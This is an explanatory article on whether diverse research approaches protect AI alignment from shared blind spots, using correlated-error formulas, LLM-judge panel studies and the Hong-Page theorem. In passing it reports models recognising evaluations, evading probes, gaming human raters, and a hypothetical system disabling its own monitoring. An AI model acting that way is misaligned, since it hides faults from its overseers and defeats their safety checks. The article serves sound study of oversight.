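# Diversity of Research Approaches and Shared Blind Spots in AI Alignment

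## What is a shared blind spot in alignment research?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. It is necessary because developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and AI agents, acquires its abilities from enormous quantities of text, and developers then adjust it with further training. The most popular method of adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers from the model and training rewards the kind they preferred. People can reward answers they do not want, because a rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a merely persuasive one will reward both.

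Alignment researchers use different tools to try to close this gap, and they disagree about what would count as closing it. Some worry that if everyone in the field, or in a single organisation, worked the same way, they would all miss the same errors. This worry is greatest for a future in which one organisation builds nearly all of the most advanced AI. One proposed remedy is pluralism, which means deliberately supporting several approaches at once, including some that look less promising. Whether pluralism would help depends on what an approach is and what kind of error can go unnoticed within one.

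### Methods, assumptions and measures of success

An approach is a set of methods, assumptions and success measures that a group of alignment researchers shares. Its boundaries are fuzzy. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly catalogue of technical AI safety work, sorted the work from 2025 into about seventy "research agendas". According to the catalogue's *Methodology*, an agenda may be united by similar methods or aims, or just by social ties among its leaders and collaborators.

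The parts of a research agenda are easiest to see in a small one, such as weak-to-strong generalisation. Its method is to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as practice for supervising systems more capable than people. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), researchers measure success by whether a technique supervises the stronger model better than RLHF does, and by how long it keeps working as capabilities increase. The underlying assumption is that this practice resembles supervising systems more capable than people.

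Alignment researchers are deeply divided by method between those who study what a model does and those who study what goes on inside it. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, call these approaches behavioural and representational, and complain that the two groups barely talk to each other. Behavioural researchers study inputs and outputs by running benchmarks, collecting ratings and training models on those ratings. They measure what users get and can work on models whose owners keep the internals private, but their methods are poorly suited to dealing with deception. Representational researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They might train a small classifier (a "probe") on those numbers to detect something the model's answer does not show, but they can mostly find only concepts they already know to look for.

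Assumptions are harder to see than methods, because people seldom write them down. The largest agenda in the Arb Research catalogue is "iterative alignment", which amounts to looking at a model's output and nudging the model towards better output. Teams at most laboratories do it, with more than 500 full-time staff in total by the catalogue's estimate. Arb Research lists many assumptions these teams must make, including that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that tuning for wanted behaviour will also remove unwanted behaviour. The list is Arb Research's reconstruction, not a statement by any team; *Methodology* describes the agenda as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

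In a 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, contrasted two assumptions about alignment. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so an alignment method has to hold in the worst case. In "Basinland", alignment is hard but there is no adversary. Training has many stable regions of behaviour, and once a model is near a good one, automated methods can move it the rest of the way. Partial solutions add up in Basinland but create a false sense of security in Adversaria, and the same encouraging test result means something different in each. Irving does not claim to know which assumption is correct.

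Researchers measure success differently partly because they have different goals. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that the term covers three ideals: systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that do not pursue goals of their own against human interests. These ideals can conflict. A team that gets a model to state fewer falsehoods has succeeded by the first, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object that the team has made a possibly hostile system more competent without adding anything to restrain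 it.

An approach becomes a paradigm when a field accepts it so widely that it determines which questions researchers ask and what counts as an answer. Something similar can happen on a small scale. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists difficulties such as "Value is fragile and hard to specify" and warns that each is a core challenge or assumption in one view of the field. Someone who holds another view might not see them as problems.

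### What makes an error a blind spot

A blind spot is an error that an approach's own methods and measures cannot reveal. Reis and La Cava illustrate this with a cleaner who switches on the ceiling light in a room full of insects. Most of the insects run under the sofas, and the cleaner catches the rest. A health inspector then switches on the same light and concludes that the room is clean, because the remaining insects can only be seen by shining a torch under the sofas.

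In alignment, training shares a blind spot with a safety test if both depend on the same thing, such as how an answer looks to a human rater. Training then removes only the faults that the test could have found, and may make the model develop others that the test can't detect. Reis and La Cava call such a pipeline "doomed to success". They cite an experiment in which Alber and colleagues trained language models on web data corrupted with medical misinformation. The corrupted models matched clean ones on the open benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical models. Alber and colleagues proposed a different check, which compares the claims in a model's answers with a database of established biomedical relations.

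Repeating work more carefully with the same method usually reveals random mistakes, but not blind spots. For example, it would usually catch a tired rater marking the worse answer as the better one, or a programmer mislabeling a column.

Researchers can make allowances for a weakness they know about, but not for a blind spot, because the results look fine. At the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), which the safety research organisation FAR.AI convened in July, speakers described two serious but known weaknesses: probes that a model learns to evade, and benchmarks graded by experts whom the models have already surpassed.

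A shared blind spot can become a known weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often wrote that it seemed to be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how aligned the model was. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness, and it is now a known weakness of behavioural testing. If the model had recognised the tests without saying so, a tester who read only its text would have seen a good result and had no reason to doubt it.

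Researchers can also have blind spots about what they are aiming for. Systems engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A team can rigorously verify a system against a mistaken specification, and more verification will only make the team more confident.

A blind spot in alignment research is shared when everyone who could catch an error works within the approach that hides it. Their errors are then correlated, meaning they occur together more often than independent errors would. A colleague who uses the same approach repeats the same check and reaches the same conclusion.

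### Techniques, approaches and organisations

People who call for diversity in alignment may mean any of three things. They may want several techniques on one system, such as safety training, an output filter and a monitor. With this approach, which engineers call defence in depth, harm occurs only if all the protections fail. They may want several research approaches in the field. Or they may want several organisations building AI, so that no one company or government decides everything. Any of these can exist without the other two.

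| Case | Techniques on each system | Approaches | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories use the same one-step training recipe | One | One | Three |
| One laboratory stacks three protections that all rest on the same assumptions | Three | One | One |
| One laboratory runs three rival teams, and each team tries its own single method on its own prototype | One | Three | One |

Most of the industry uses a single approach, iterative alignment. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes a similar complaint about newer alignment groups such as Redwood, ARC, Anthropic and Ought. They all differ from MIRI, for years the field's central organisation, but their approaches are correlated with one another, so counting organisations would overstate the variety of ideas.

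A count of techniques can mislead in the same way. Inoculation prompting means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training so that mild misbehaviour does not spread into other kinds. Steering means adjusting a finished model's internal activations while it runs. The two techniques work very differently, but their entries in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time: Steering* (2025), list the same background assumptions, word for word. If one of those assumptions is false, it is false for both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) states that in the extreme case, if all techniques failed under exactly the same conditions, combining them would add no protection.

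*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run AI project give each research agenda its own team, since nobody yet knows which agenda, if any, will produce results. The teams could later merge if one direction looked especially promising. But having several teams is not enough by itself to prevent shared blind spots. OpenAI has separate groups for alignment, safety systems and preparedness, but we can't tell from this structure whether the groups would miss different errors.

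### The argument about a single dominant project

A single dominant project is one organisation that does nearly all frontier AI development and the alignment research attached to it. None exists now, as several American and Chinese companies are building advanced models, but writers have described various ways one could arise. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* discusses a project that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work) first and turns its lead into a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a US government takeover of AGI development, without endorsing or predicting it. The government might not need to nationalise any company, because under the Defense Production Act it could perhaps claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers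 dispute how feasible that is. The project could also belong to several countries, as in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*.

Such a project would have few qualified critics. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, and that with a single project fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. An honest error is not malpractice, but much the same people would be the ones to notice it. (Forethought's own tentative verdict against centralisation rests on the concentration of power, and not on blind spots.)

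The worry then runs like this:

1. Every approach to alignment has blind spots.
2. People who share an approach share its blind spots.
3. A single dominant project would converge on one approach.
4. Some alignment errors leave no chance of correction after deployment.
5. Therefore a single dominant project could be confidently wrong: it could deploy a dangerously misaligned system after all its own checks had come back clean.

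The confidence comes from the first three premises together. The project's researchers look in the same places, their checks agree, and they mistake that agreement for confirmation. In most engineering, failures in use would eventually correct them, but premise 4 rules that out. The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that at least one error in the blind spot is uncorrectable. Without it, even dozens of blind spots might hide only small faults that users would report within a week.

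Some evidence on premise 1 comes from surveys of how alignment techniques fail. Dung and Mai start from the view that every technique has failure modes, meaning conditions under which there is a real chance it won't keep a system safe. They compare seven techniques across seven such conditions. Researchers may already know about a failure mode and test for it, so it isn't necessarily a blind spot. Cases where a system passed one approach's checks and another method then found a problem would be more direct evidence.

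Researchers can partly test Premise 2 by counting how often separate people, separately written programs or separately trained models fail on the same cases, and comparing that with the number expected if their errors were independent. The answer may be a matter of degree, since two people with the same training may still differ in what makes them suspicious.

No such project exists, so nobody can directly observe whether premise 3 holds. It can only be judged by analogy, from how scientific communities have settled on one approach in the past, what models of research communities predict, and how alignment researchers divide their effort now. Irving estimates the total effort so far at a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. The project's own rules also affect whether the premise holds, and a rule like Hastings-Woodhouse's one team per agenda is meant to make it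 false.

The evidence for premise 4 is mostly argument about systems more capable than any in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Hastings-Woodhouse holds that losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. In Irving's Basinland, more errors would be recoverable. The international report also finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. This makes errors more likely to reach deployment, but it doesn't show whether anyone could still fix them there.

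## How much do extra opinions help when their errors are correlated?

A laboratory that does not trust one safety check can add a second. If each check misses one dangerous model in ten and the misses are independent, two checks together miss only one in a hundred, and three miss one in a thousand. This defence in depth gives less protection when the checks share a blind spot, and a few short formulas give the size of the loss. The same formulas matter for pluralism because they show when an opinion from a less accurate source that makes different errors is worth having.

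### Two checks on the same error

Suppose each of two checks misses a dangerous model with probability p. Let A be 1 when the first check misses and 0 when it doesn't, and let B do the same for the second. Both checks miss exactly when A × B is 1, so the chance of a joint failure is the average value of A × B. That average equals the product of the separate averages, p², plus the covariance of A and B, which measures how far they vary together. The correlation ρ (rho) is the covariance divided by the variance, and the variance of a yes-or-no quantity like A is p(1 − p). So:

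P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each check misses a dangerous model with probability p = 0.1, the chance that both miss it is 0.01 when their errors are independent (ρ = 0), 0.055 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.1 when ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 the second check adds nothing, and at ρ = 0.5 it reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model by half as much as an independent check would. Once the first check has missed a dangerous model, the second misses it with probability 0.55 at ρ = 0.5, although its overall miss rate is still 0.1.

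The same correlation increases joint failures by a larger factor when the checks are more accurate. At ρ = 0.5, two checks that each miss 10% of cases fail together 5.5 times as often as independent checks would, while two that each miss 1% fail together about 50 times as often. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a similar effect in three advanced language models from different companies that were asked to pick the better of two answers. The models were about 92% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The formula predicts that two such models will err together 7.4 times as often as independent ones, and the measured figure was 7.7.

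Correlation can also be negative if one check tends to catch what the other misses. At p = 0.1 it can go as low as −1/9, where the two never fail together. Two approaches chosen to cover each other's weaknesses could therefore do better than two independent ones.

With three or more checks, the correlation between pairs no longer determines the chance that all of them fail. That chance stays high as checks are added if they share a blind spot. Suppose 5% of dangerous models fall in a blind spot common to every check, and each check independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each check still misses one dangerous model in ten overall. A second check lowers the combined miss rate to 5.3%, which is almost all the improvement that extra checks can provide. Three checks together miss 5.01%, and a hundred miss 5%.

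*trajectory-judge* (2026) gives a small example, in which a language model checked each record of an AI agent's actions for faults three times and the majority vote decided. The vote missed 42 records in which the agent's reply contained an unsupported claim, and on 32 of them none of the three runs had objected. Voting took three times as many runs and brought no measurable gain, though all three votes came from the same fairly small model, so the panel had very little diversity.

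### The effective number of opinions

Many opinions are estimates, such as a probability that a system is safe, and people often combine them by averaging. Suppose n people each make an estimate whose error is zero on average and has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

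σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten opinions correlated at 0.3 are worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 3 opinions | 10 opinions | 100 opinions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
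| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

However many reviewers a laboratory hires, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent reviewers, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, even ten thousand reviewers are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones, while ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to more than five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for estimates with normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low".

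LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, are a convenient test case because researchers can give many of them the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) ran nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges and the first five equivalent to 1.96. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%.

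Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one was expected. Some of this could come from pairs that are hard for everybody, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed and found that it explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

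The effective number doesn't measure how accurate the opinions are. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six advanced ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three advanced judges from different companies reached 93.3%, although its effective number was only 1.4. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

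Treating correlated votes as independent can lead to overconfidence. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare two sets of answers on repeated samples of 100 questions. In 28% of the samples from one category, a statistical test that counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence found a significant difference, while a test that counted each question once did not.

### The diversity prediction theorem

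The effective number describes what to expect across many cases. There is also an exact relation for a single case, which Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, named the diversity prediction theorem. A group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. If the truth is θ, the n estimates are s₁ to sₙ, and c is their average, then:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

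The proof takes a few lines. Each member's error can be split in two:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring this gives (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)². When we average over all the members, the middle term vanishes because the deviations sᵢ − c from an average always add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the spread plus the group's squared error. Subtracting the spread from both sides gives the theorem.

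The proof doesn't require the estimates to be independent, or even sensible. Since the spread can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. In Page's example, seven forecasters predicted when each of the top twelve picks would go in the 2005 draft of American football players. Their average squared error was 137.3, the spread was 102.9, and the squared error of the averaged forecast was the difference, 34.4. The averaged forecast beat even the best individual forecaster, whose squared error was 75, but this doesn't always happen.

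Two invented groups show what the spread is doing. The truth in both cases is 40.

| Estimates | Group average | Group's squared error | Average individual squared error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 400 | 466.7 | 66.7 |
| 10, 40, 70 | 40 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The members of the second group are less accurate on average, but their errors cancel, so the mean of their guesses is exactly right. Everyone in the first group guessed too low. Averaging their guesses removes their disagreement but not the error they share, and adding a hundred more people who guessed between 10 and 30 wouldn't remove it either.

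Shared bias of this kind is easy to produce. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 139 students to guess the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The average guess for the strip was only 1.8% too short, but the average guess for the 784-page book was 561 pages. In a similar experiment with a jar of sweets, where the crowd also guessed low, one student picked at random was more likely to be within 5% of the truth than the average guess of twenty or more students.

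### What the theorem does not show

Page concluded that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, and called this a mathematical fact. The spread of the estimates and their average error have equal weight in the equation. But both are calculated from the same estimates, so we can't assume that the average error stays the same when the spread increases. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) makes this objection in a longer attack on a separate result, the diversity-trumps-ability theorem.

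If someone who guesses 120 joins the second group above (10, 40 and 70), the spread almost triples, from 600 to 1,650. The average individual error rises even more, from 600 to 2,050, and the group's squared error rises from 0 to 400. If the same person instead joins the first group (10, 20 and 30), the group's average moves from 20 to 45 and its squared error drops from 400 to 25. The newcomer's own error is the same in both cases. Whether adding them helps depends on whether that error offsets one the group already has, and judging this requires knowing something about the truth.

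Romaniega also points out that a large enough improvement in individual accuracy is certain to help the group, because the group's error can't exceed the average individual error. No increase in spread guarantees an improvement. Page got this wrong in one lecture, saying that a crowd can only be badly wrong if its diversity is small. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets it right in a book, which warns against simply picking the three people who differ most.

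Nobre and Fontanari looked for the effect by drawing thousands of random groups from their students and comparing each group's spread with its error. For the jar of sweets, the correlation was close to zero at every group size, and for the paper strip it ranged from 0.28 to −0.11. Spread alone was thus nearly useless as a sign of accuracy. This is limited evidence about pluralism, because all the groups came from the same pool of science and engineering students and their spreads differed by chance. The experiment did not add people who estimated by a different method.

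Part of Page's claim holds despite the criticism. Between two equally accurate candidates, the one who adds more spread to the group's predictions is the better choice, and the theorem gives the exact size of the advantage. Pluralists need a stronger claim, though, because they want to support some approaches that look less promising.

### When a less accurate member helps

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice when they build ensembles, which are sets of models whose outputs they average. Training involves chance, for instance in the sample of data, so the same model trained again would give a somewhat different prediction. Ueda and Nakano used this in 1996 to separate the expected squared error of an ensemble of M models into three parts. As *DICE* (2021), a paper on making neural networks in an ensemble differ, restates it:

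expected squared error = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Bias is the error that would remain if one retrained the models endlessly and averaged the results. Variance is how much a single model's prediction varies around its own average from one training run to the next, and covariance is how much two models' predictions vary together. As the ensemble grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, but the covariance term does not. If all the models have the same variance and correlation, these two terms add up to the variance divided by the effective number. Bias is a separate term, so even a panel with a high effective number can be badly wrong.

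Averaging can reduce bias when the models come from different families, because their biases can differ and partly cancel. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that if all the models belong to one family, such as neural networks of a single design, the ensemble has the same bias as its average member. By analogy, pooling the views of alignment researchers who share an approach would average out their disagreements about details but not the bias that comes from the approach.

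Wood and colleagues also warn against maximising diversity for its own sake, because greater diversity reduces error only if bias and variance stay fixed. In one experiment on recognising handwritten digits, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but performed worse, because its members were so much weaker. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) likewise describes an optimum level of diversity, set by the trade-off among the three terms.

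How weak can a new member be and still help? Perrone and Cooper (1992), in *When Networks Disagree*, write the expected squared error of an average as the sum of the expected products of every pair of members' errors (each member also paired with itself), divided by the square of the number of members. Comparing that sum before and after someone joins gives a rule. Let a group of N have expected squared error E. Let the newcomer's expected squared error be v, and let k be the expected product of the newcomer's error and the group's. Then adding the newcomer to a plain average helps if:

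v + 2Nk < (2N + 1)E

If ten unbiased researchers have equal error variance and independent errors, adding an independent, unbiased newcomer helps as long as the newcomer's variance is less than 2.1 times that of each researcher. If the ten have errors correlated at 0.3, the limit rises to about 7.8 times, because a group with shared errors gains more from an independent opinion. But if the newcomer's errors are also correlated with theirs at 0.3, the limit falls to about 1.2 times. So there is a sound mathematical case for funding an approach that looks much less accurate, but only if it really does fail in different places from the existing ones.

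A group can give its members' opinions different weights. Perrone and Cooper derive the weights that minimise the expected squared error, and the resulting combination is never worse than the best single member or the plain average. To calculate these weights, someone must first measure how the members' errors are correlated, using cases where the right answer is known, and the calculation becomes unstable when two members are near-duplicates. Alignment researchers could do this for errors that eventually come to light, but not for a blind spot that everyone shares, because they would have no right answers to measure against.

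### When one critic should outweigh the average

All of this assumes that the group wants an accurate average. But a decision about whether to deploy an AI system may depend on whether anyone has found a fatal flaw. Suppose ten reviewers rate a system's safety from 0 to 10. Nine see no problem and give it a 9. The tenth has found a way for the system to disable its own monitoring, and gives it a 1. The average is 8.2. If 1 is the correct rating, the diversity prediction theorem still holds, and the group is still more accurate than its average member, but the average hides the flaw. A project that pools many research results into a single estimate of risk can hide a flaw in the same way.

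*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares majority voting with a veto. In the study, 14 language models judged feedback that other models had written on students' faulty programs, and human experts labelled part of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The researchers needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best threshold.

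Vetoes can also block safe systems. If ten critics each wrongly object to 5% of safe systems, independently of one another, and any one of them can stop deployment, they will block about 40% of safe systems. A project can lower that share by asking critics to demonstrate the flaw, for example with a test that others can repeat. Most false objections would then fail, and a demonstrated flaw would still count in full no matter how many people had missed it.

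Under such a rule, a flaw gets through only if every critic misses it, which is the joint failure that the first formula describes. An extra critic from a different approach therefore helps more than it would in an average, because even a critic who is usually wrong can be the only one to find a real flaw. But even with the veto, the judges in Jain and colleagues' experiment let through more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, because fewer than four of the 14 objected to it.

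## Does a diverse group outperform a more able one?

Averages, votes and vetoes combine opinions that people have already formed. Much of alignment research is more like a search, in which one team takes a problem as far as it can and another carries on from there. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that in such a search a team picked at random from a pool of intelligent solvers does better than a team of the pool's best members. This diversity-trumps-ability theorem has been popular well outside mathematics. Philosophers have used it to argue for variety in science, and it appeared in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

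If Hong and Page's result applied to alignment, it would be a strong argument for pluralism, because it would justify supporting approaches that look less promising. Hong and Page offered a proof and a computer simulation, which need separate treatment because some of the most damaging objections to the proof do not affect the simulation.

### The theorem and its conditions

A problem in the theorem is a finite set of states, or candidate solutions, each with a value between 0 and 1. A solver is a rule that takes any state and returns a state. Its ability is the average value it reaches over all the possible starting points. Romaniega counts eleven conditions, some of which Hong and Page left unstated. They can be condensed to seven:

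1. All solvers value the states in the same way. One state is the best, and no two states have equal value.
2. A solver never makes things worse. It either leaves a state alone or moves to a better one, and using it twice in a row achieves no more than using it once.
3. No solver reaches the best state from every starting point.
4. From every state except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
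5. One solver has a higher average than all the others.
6. Solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can improve the result.
7. The pool contains unlimited copies of every solver, and a group may include several copies of the same one.

The random group consists of N₁ solvers drawn from the pool. The "best" group consists of the N₁ solvers with the highest averages in a separate, larger draw of N solvers. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are sizes N₁ and N for which the random group outperforms the best group.

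A large enough random group almost certainly contains at least one copy of every solver, so by condition 4 it can't get stuck below the best state. But if N is much larger than N₁, the second draw contains enough copies of the best solver to fill the best group. By condition 2 these copies do no better together than one would alone, and by condition 3 one alone sometimes fails.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws determine the random group, which has a less than 0.1% chance of missing any of the six. Ten thousand more throws produce the candidates for the best group, and the best fifty are all copies of the same solver. The theorem therefore compares a team of all six solvers with one of the six working alone.

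### An example with four states

Romaniega gives a small problem that meets the conditions. The states are a, b, c and d, and each solver moves between them as follows.

| Starting state | Value | Solver 1 goes to | Solver 2 goes to | Solver 3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If all four starting points are equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75, while solvers 2 and 3 average 0.6875 each. Groups do better or worse depending on who is in them:

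| Group | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of copies of solver 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8125 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Starting from a, solver 1 gets to b and is stuck. Solver 2 then moves from b to c, and solver 1 moves from c to d. Together they always reach the optimum.

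Romaniega writes that no group can outperform solver 1 here unless it includes solver 1. This is wrong for the average score, because the two weaker solvers together average 0.8125, which is higher than solver 1's average. They do worse than solver 1 when the problem starts at c but better when it starts at a or b, so their average stays higher as long as the problem starts at a or b more often than at c.

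Diversity clearly has an effect in this example, which Page calls superadditivity, meaning that tools can be worth more in combination than separately. In an interview with Farrell in *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Page also objected to treating ability as one-dimensional and a group's ability as the sum of its members'. The example supports this objection, since solvers 2 and 3 have identical scores but differ in what they add to solver 1. Solver 1 becomes perfect when paired with solver 2 but gains nothing from solver 3, because solver 3 never makes a move that solver 1 couldn't match.

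But the comparison between "diverse" and "best" groups depends a lot on allowing copies of the same solver. If a group must consist of two different solvers, the best pair is solver 1 plus one of the two tied for second place. With a coin toss to break the tie, this pair averages 0.875, while a pair chosen at random averages 0.854, so choosing by ability is slightly better. With teams of three, the two groups are identical because each contains every solver.

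The requirement of a unique best solver matters for the same reason. In another of Romaniega's examples, two solvers tie for first place and each can make the moves the other can't. A group of the best would include both and always find the optimum, so no random group could beat it.

It is strange to assume that people are copies of one another. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall, while ten human painters would probably divide up the house. The assumption is less strange for AI systems, since a laboratory can run a thousand copies of one model. Chance makes those copies behave somewhat differently on each run, but the *trajectory-judge* experiment found no measurable gain from having one model vote three times.

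### Why the random team won the simulation

In Hong and Page's simulation, every solver is different, even in the best group, so the comparison is much closer to the one an employer or funder would face.

The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height, and higher points are better solutions. A solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the list 3, 8, 2 checks the point three places ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then checks eight ahead, then two, and keeps cycling through the list until none of its steps leads to a higher point. Its score is the average height at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped.

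The random group scored slightly higher than the best group. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, report Hong and Page's scores for groups of ten as 94.53 for the random group and 92.56 for the best. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 different rings. The random groups averaged 94.82 and the best groups 92.53, and the random group scored higher on 97.6% of the rings.

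The best solvers lost because they were so alike. On one ring that Grim and colleagues describe, all nine of the best solvers used the steps 4 and 12, and the whole group had only five different step lengths. Nine randomly chosen solvers have, on average, about eleven of the twelve possible step lengths between them. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that a random group of ten had all twelve nearly half the time, so it was simply trying every available step. Trying every step is a good way to search when each try takes little effort and anyone can see which of two points is higher.

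### Critics and defenders

Thompson found an error in the theorem as Hong and Page first stated it: they had not required every state to have a different value. If two states are equally good, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back. The group then cycles between them and never reaches the optimum, even though someone can always make a move. Condition 1 now rules this out. According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in a 2015 reply that the gap is easy to work around, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

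More harshly, Thompson says that the corrected theorem has "no mathematical interest and little content". It assumes that the whole group always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails, then concludes that the group is better. Romaniega agrees, and proves the same conclusion in a few lines without using probability or copies of solvers.

In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) reply that every theorem is contained in its premises and that this one still surprises people who trust experts. Landemore, a political theorist, had earlier used the theorem to defend democracy, arguing that a random group of people who think differently beats "a bunch of Einsteins". The reply is a fair defence of theorems in general, but the surprise comes from imagining several different Einsteins, while the group in the theorem consists of copies of a single Einstein.

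Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness and has nothing to do with diversity. Hong and Page measured the difference between two solvers by comparing their lists position by position. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 are as different as possible by that measure, although they contain the same steps. Thompson built groups that were maximally diverse by that measure, and they did worse than the median random group.

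Singer's 2019 reply, *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability*, introduced a different measure, coverage, which depends on how many of the available step lengths a group's members have between them. Grim and colleagues found that groups chosen for maximum coverage did significantly better than random ones, which is hard to explain if randomness is the cause. Thompson's own data also support this. In one run with step lengths up to 20, the ten best solvers had 10 different step lengths and a sample random group had 19. The two groups differ much less on Hong and Page's measure, with scores of 120 and 131 out of a possible 135.

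Two alignment research approaches can differ in vocabulary, institution and mathematics and still try the same steps. A funder who wanted diversity to improve coverage would have to ask which errors each approach could find that the others could not.

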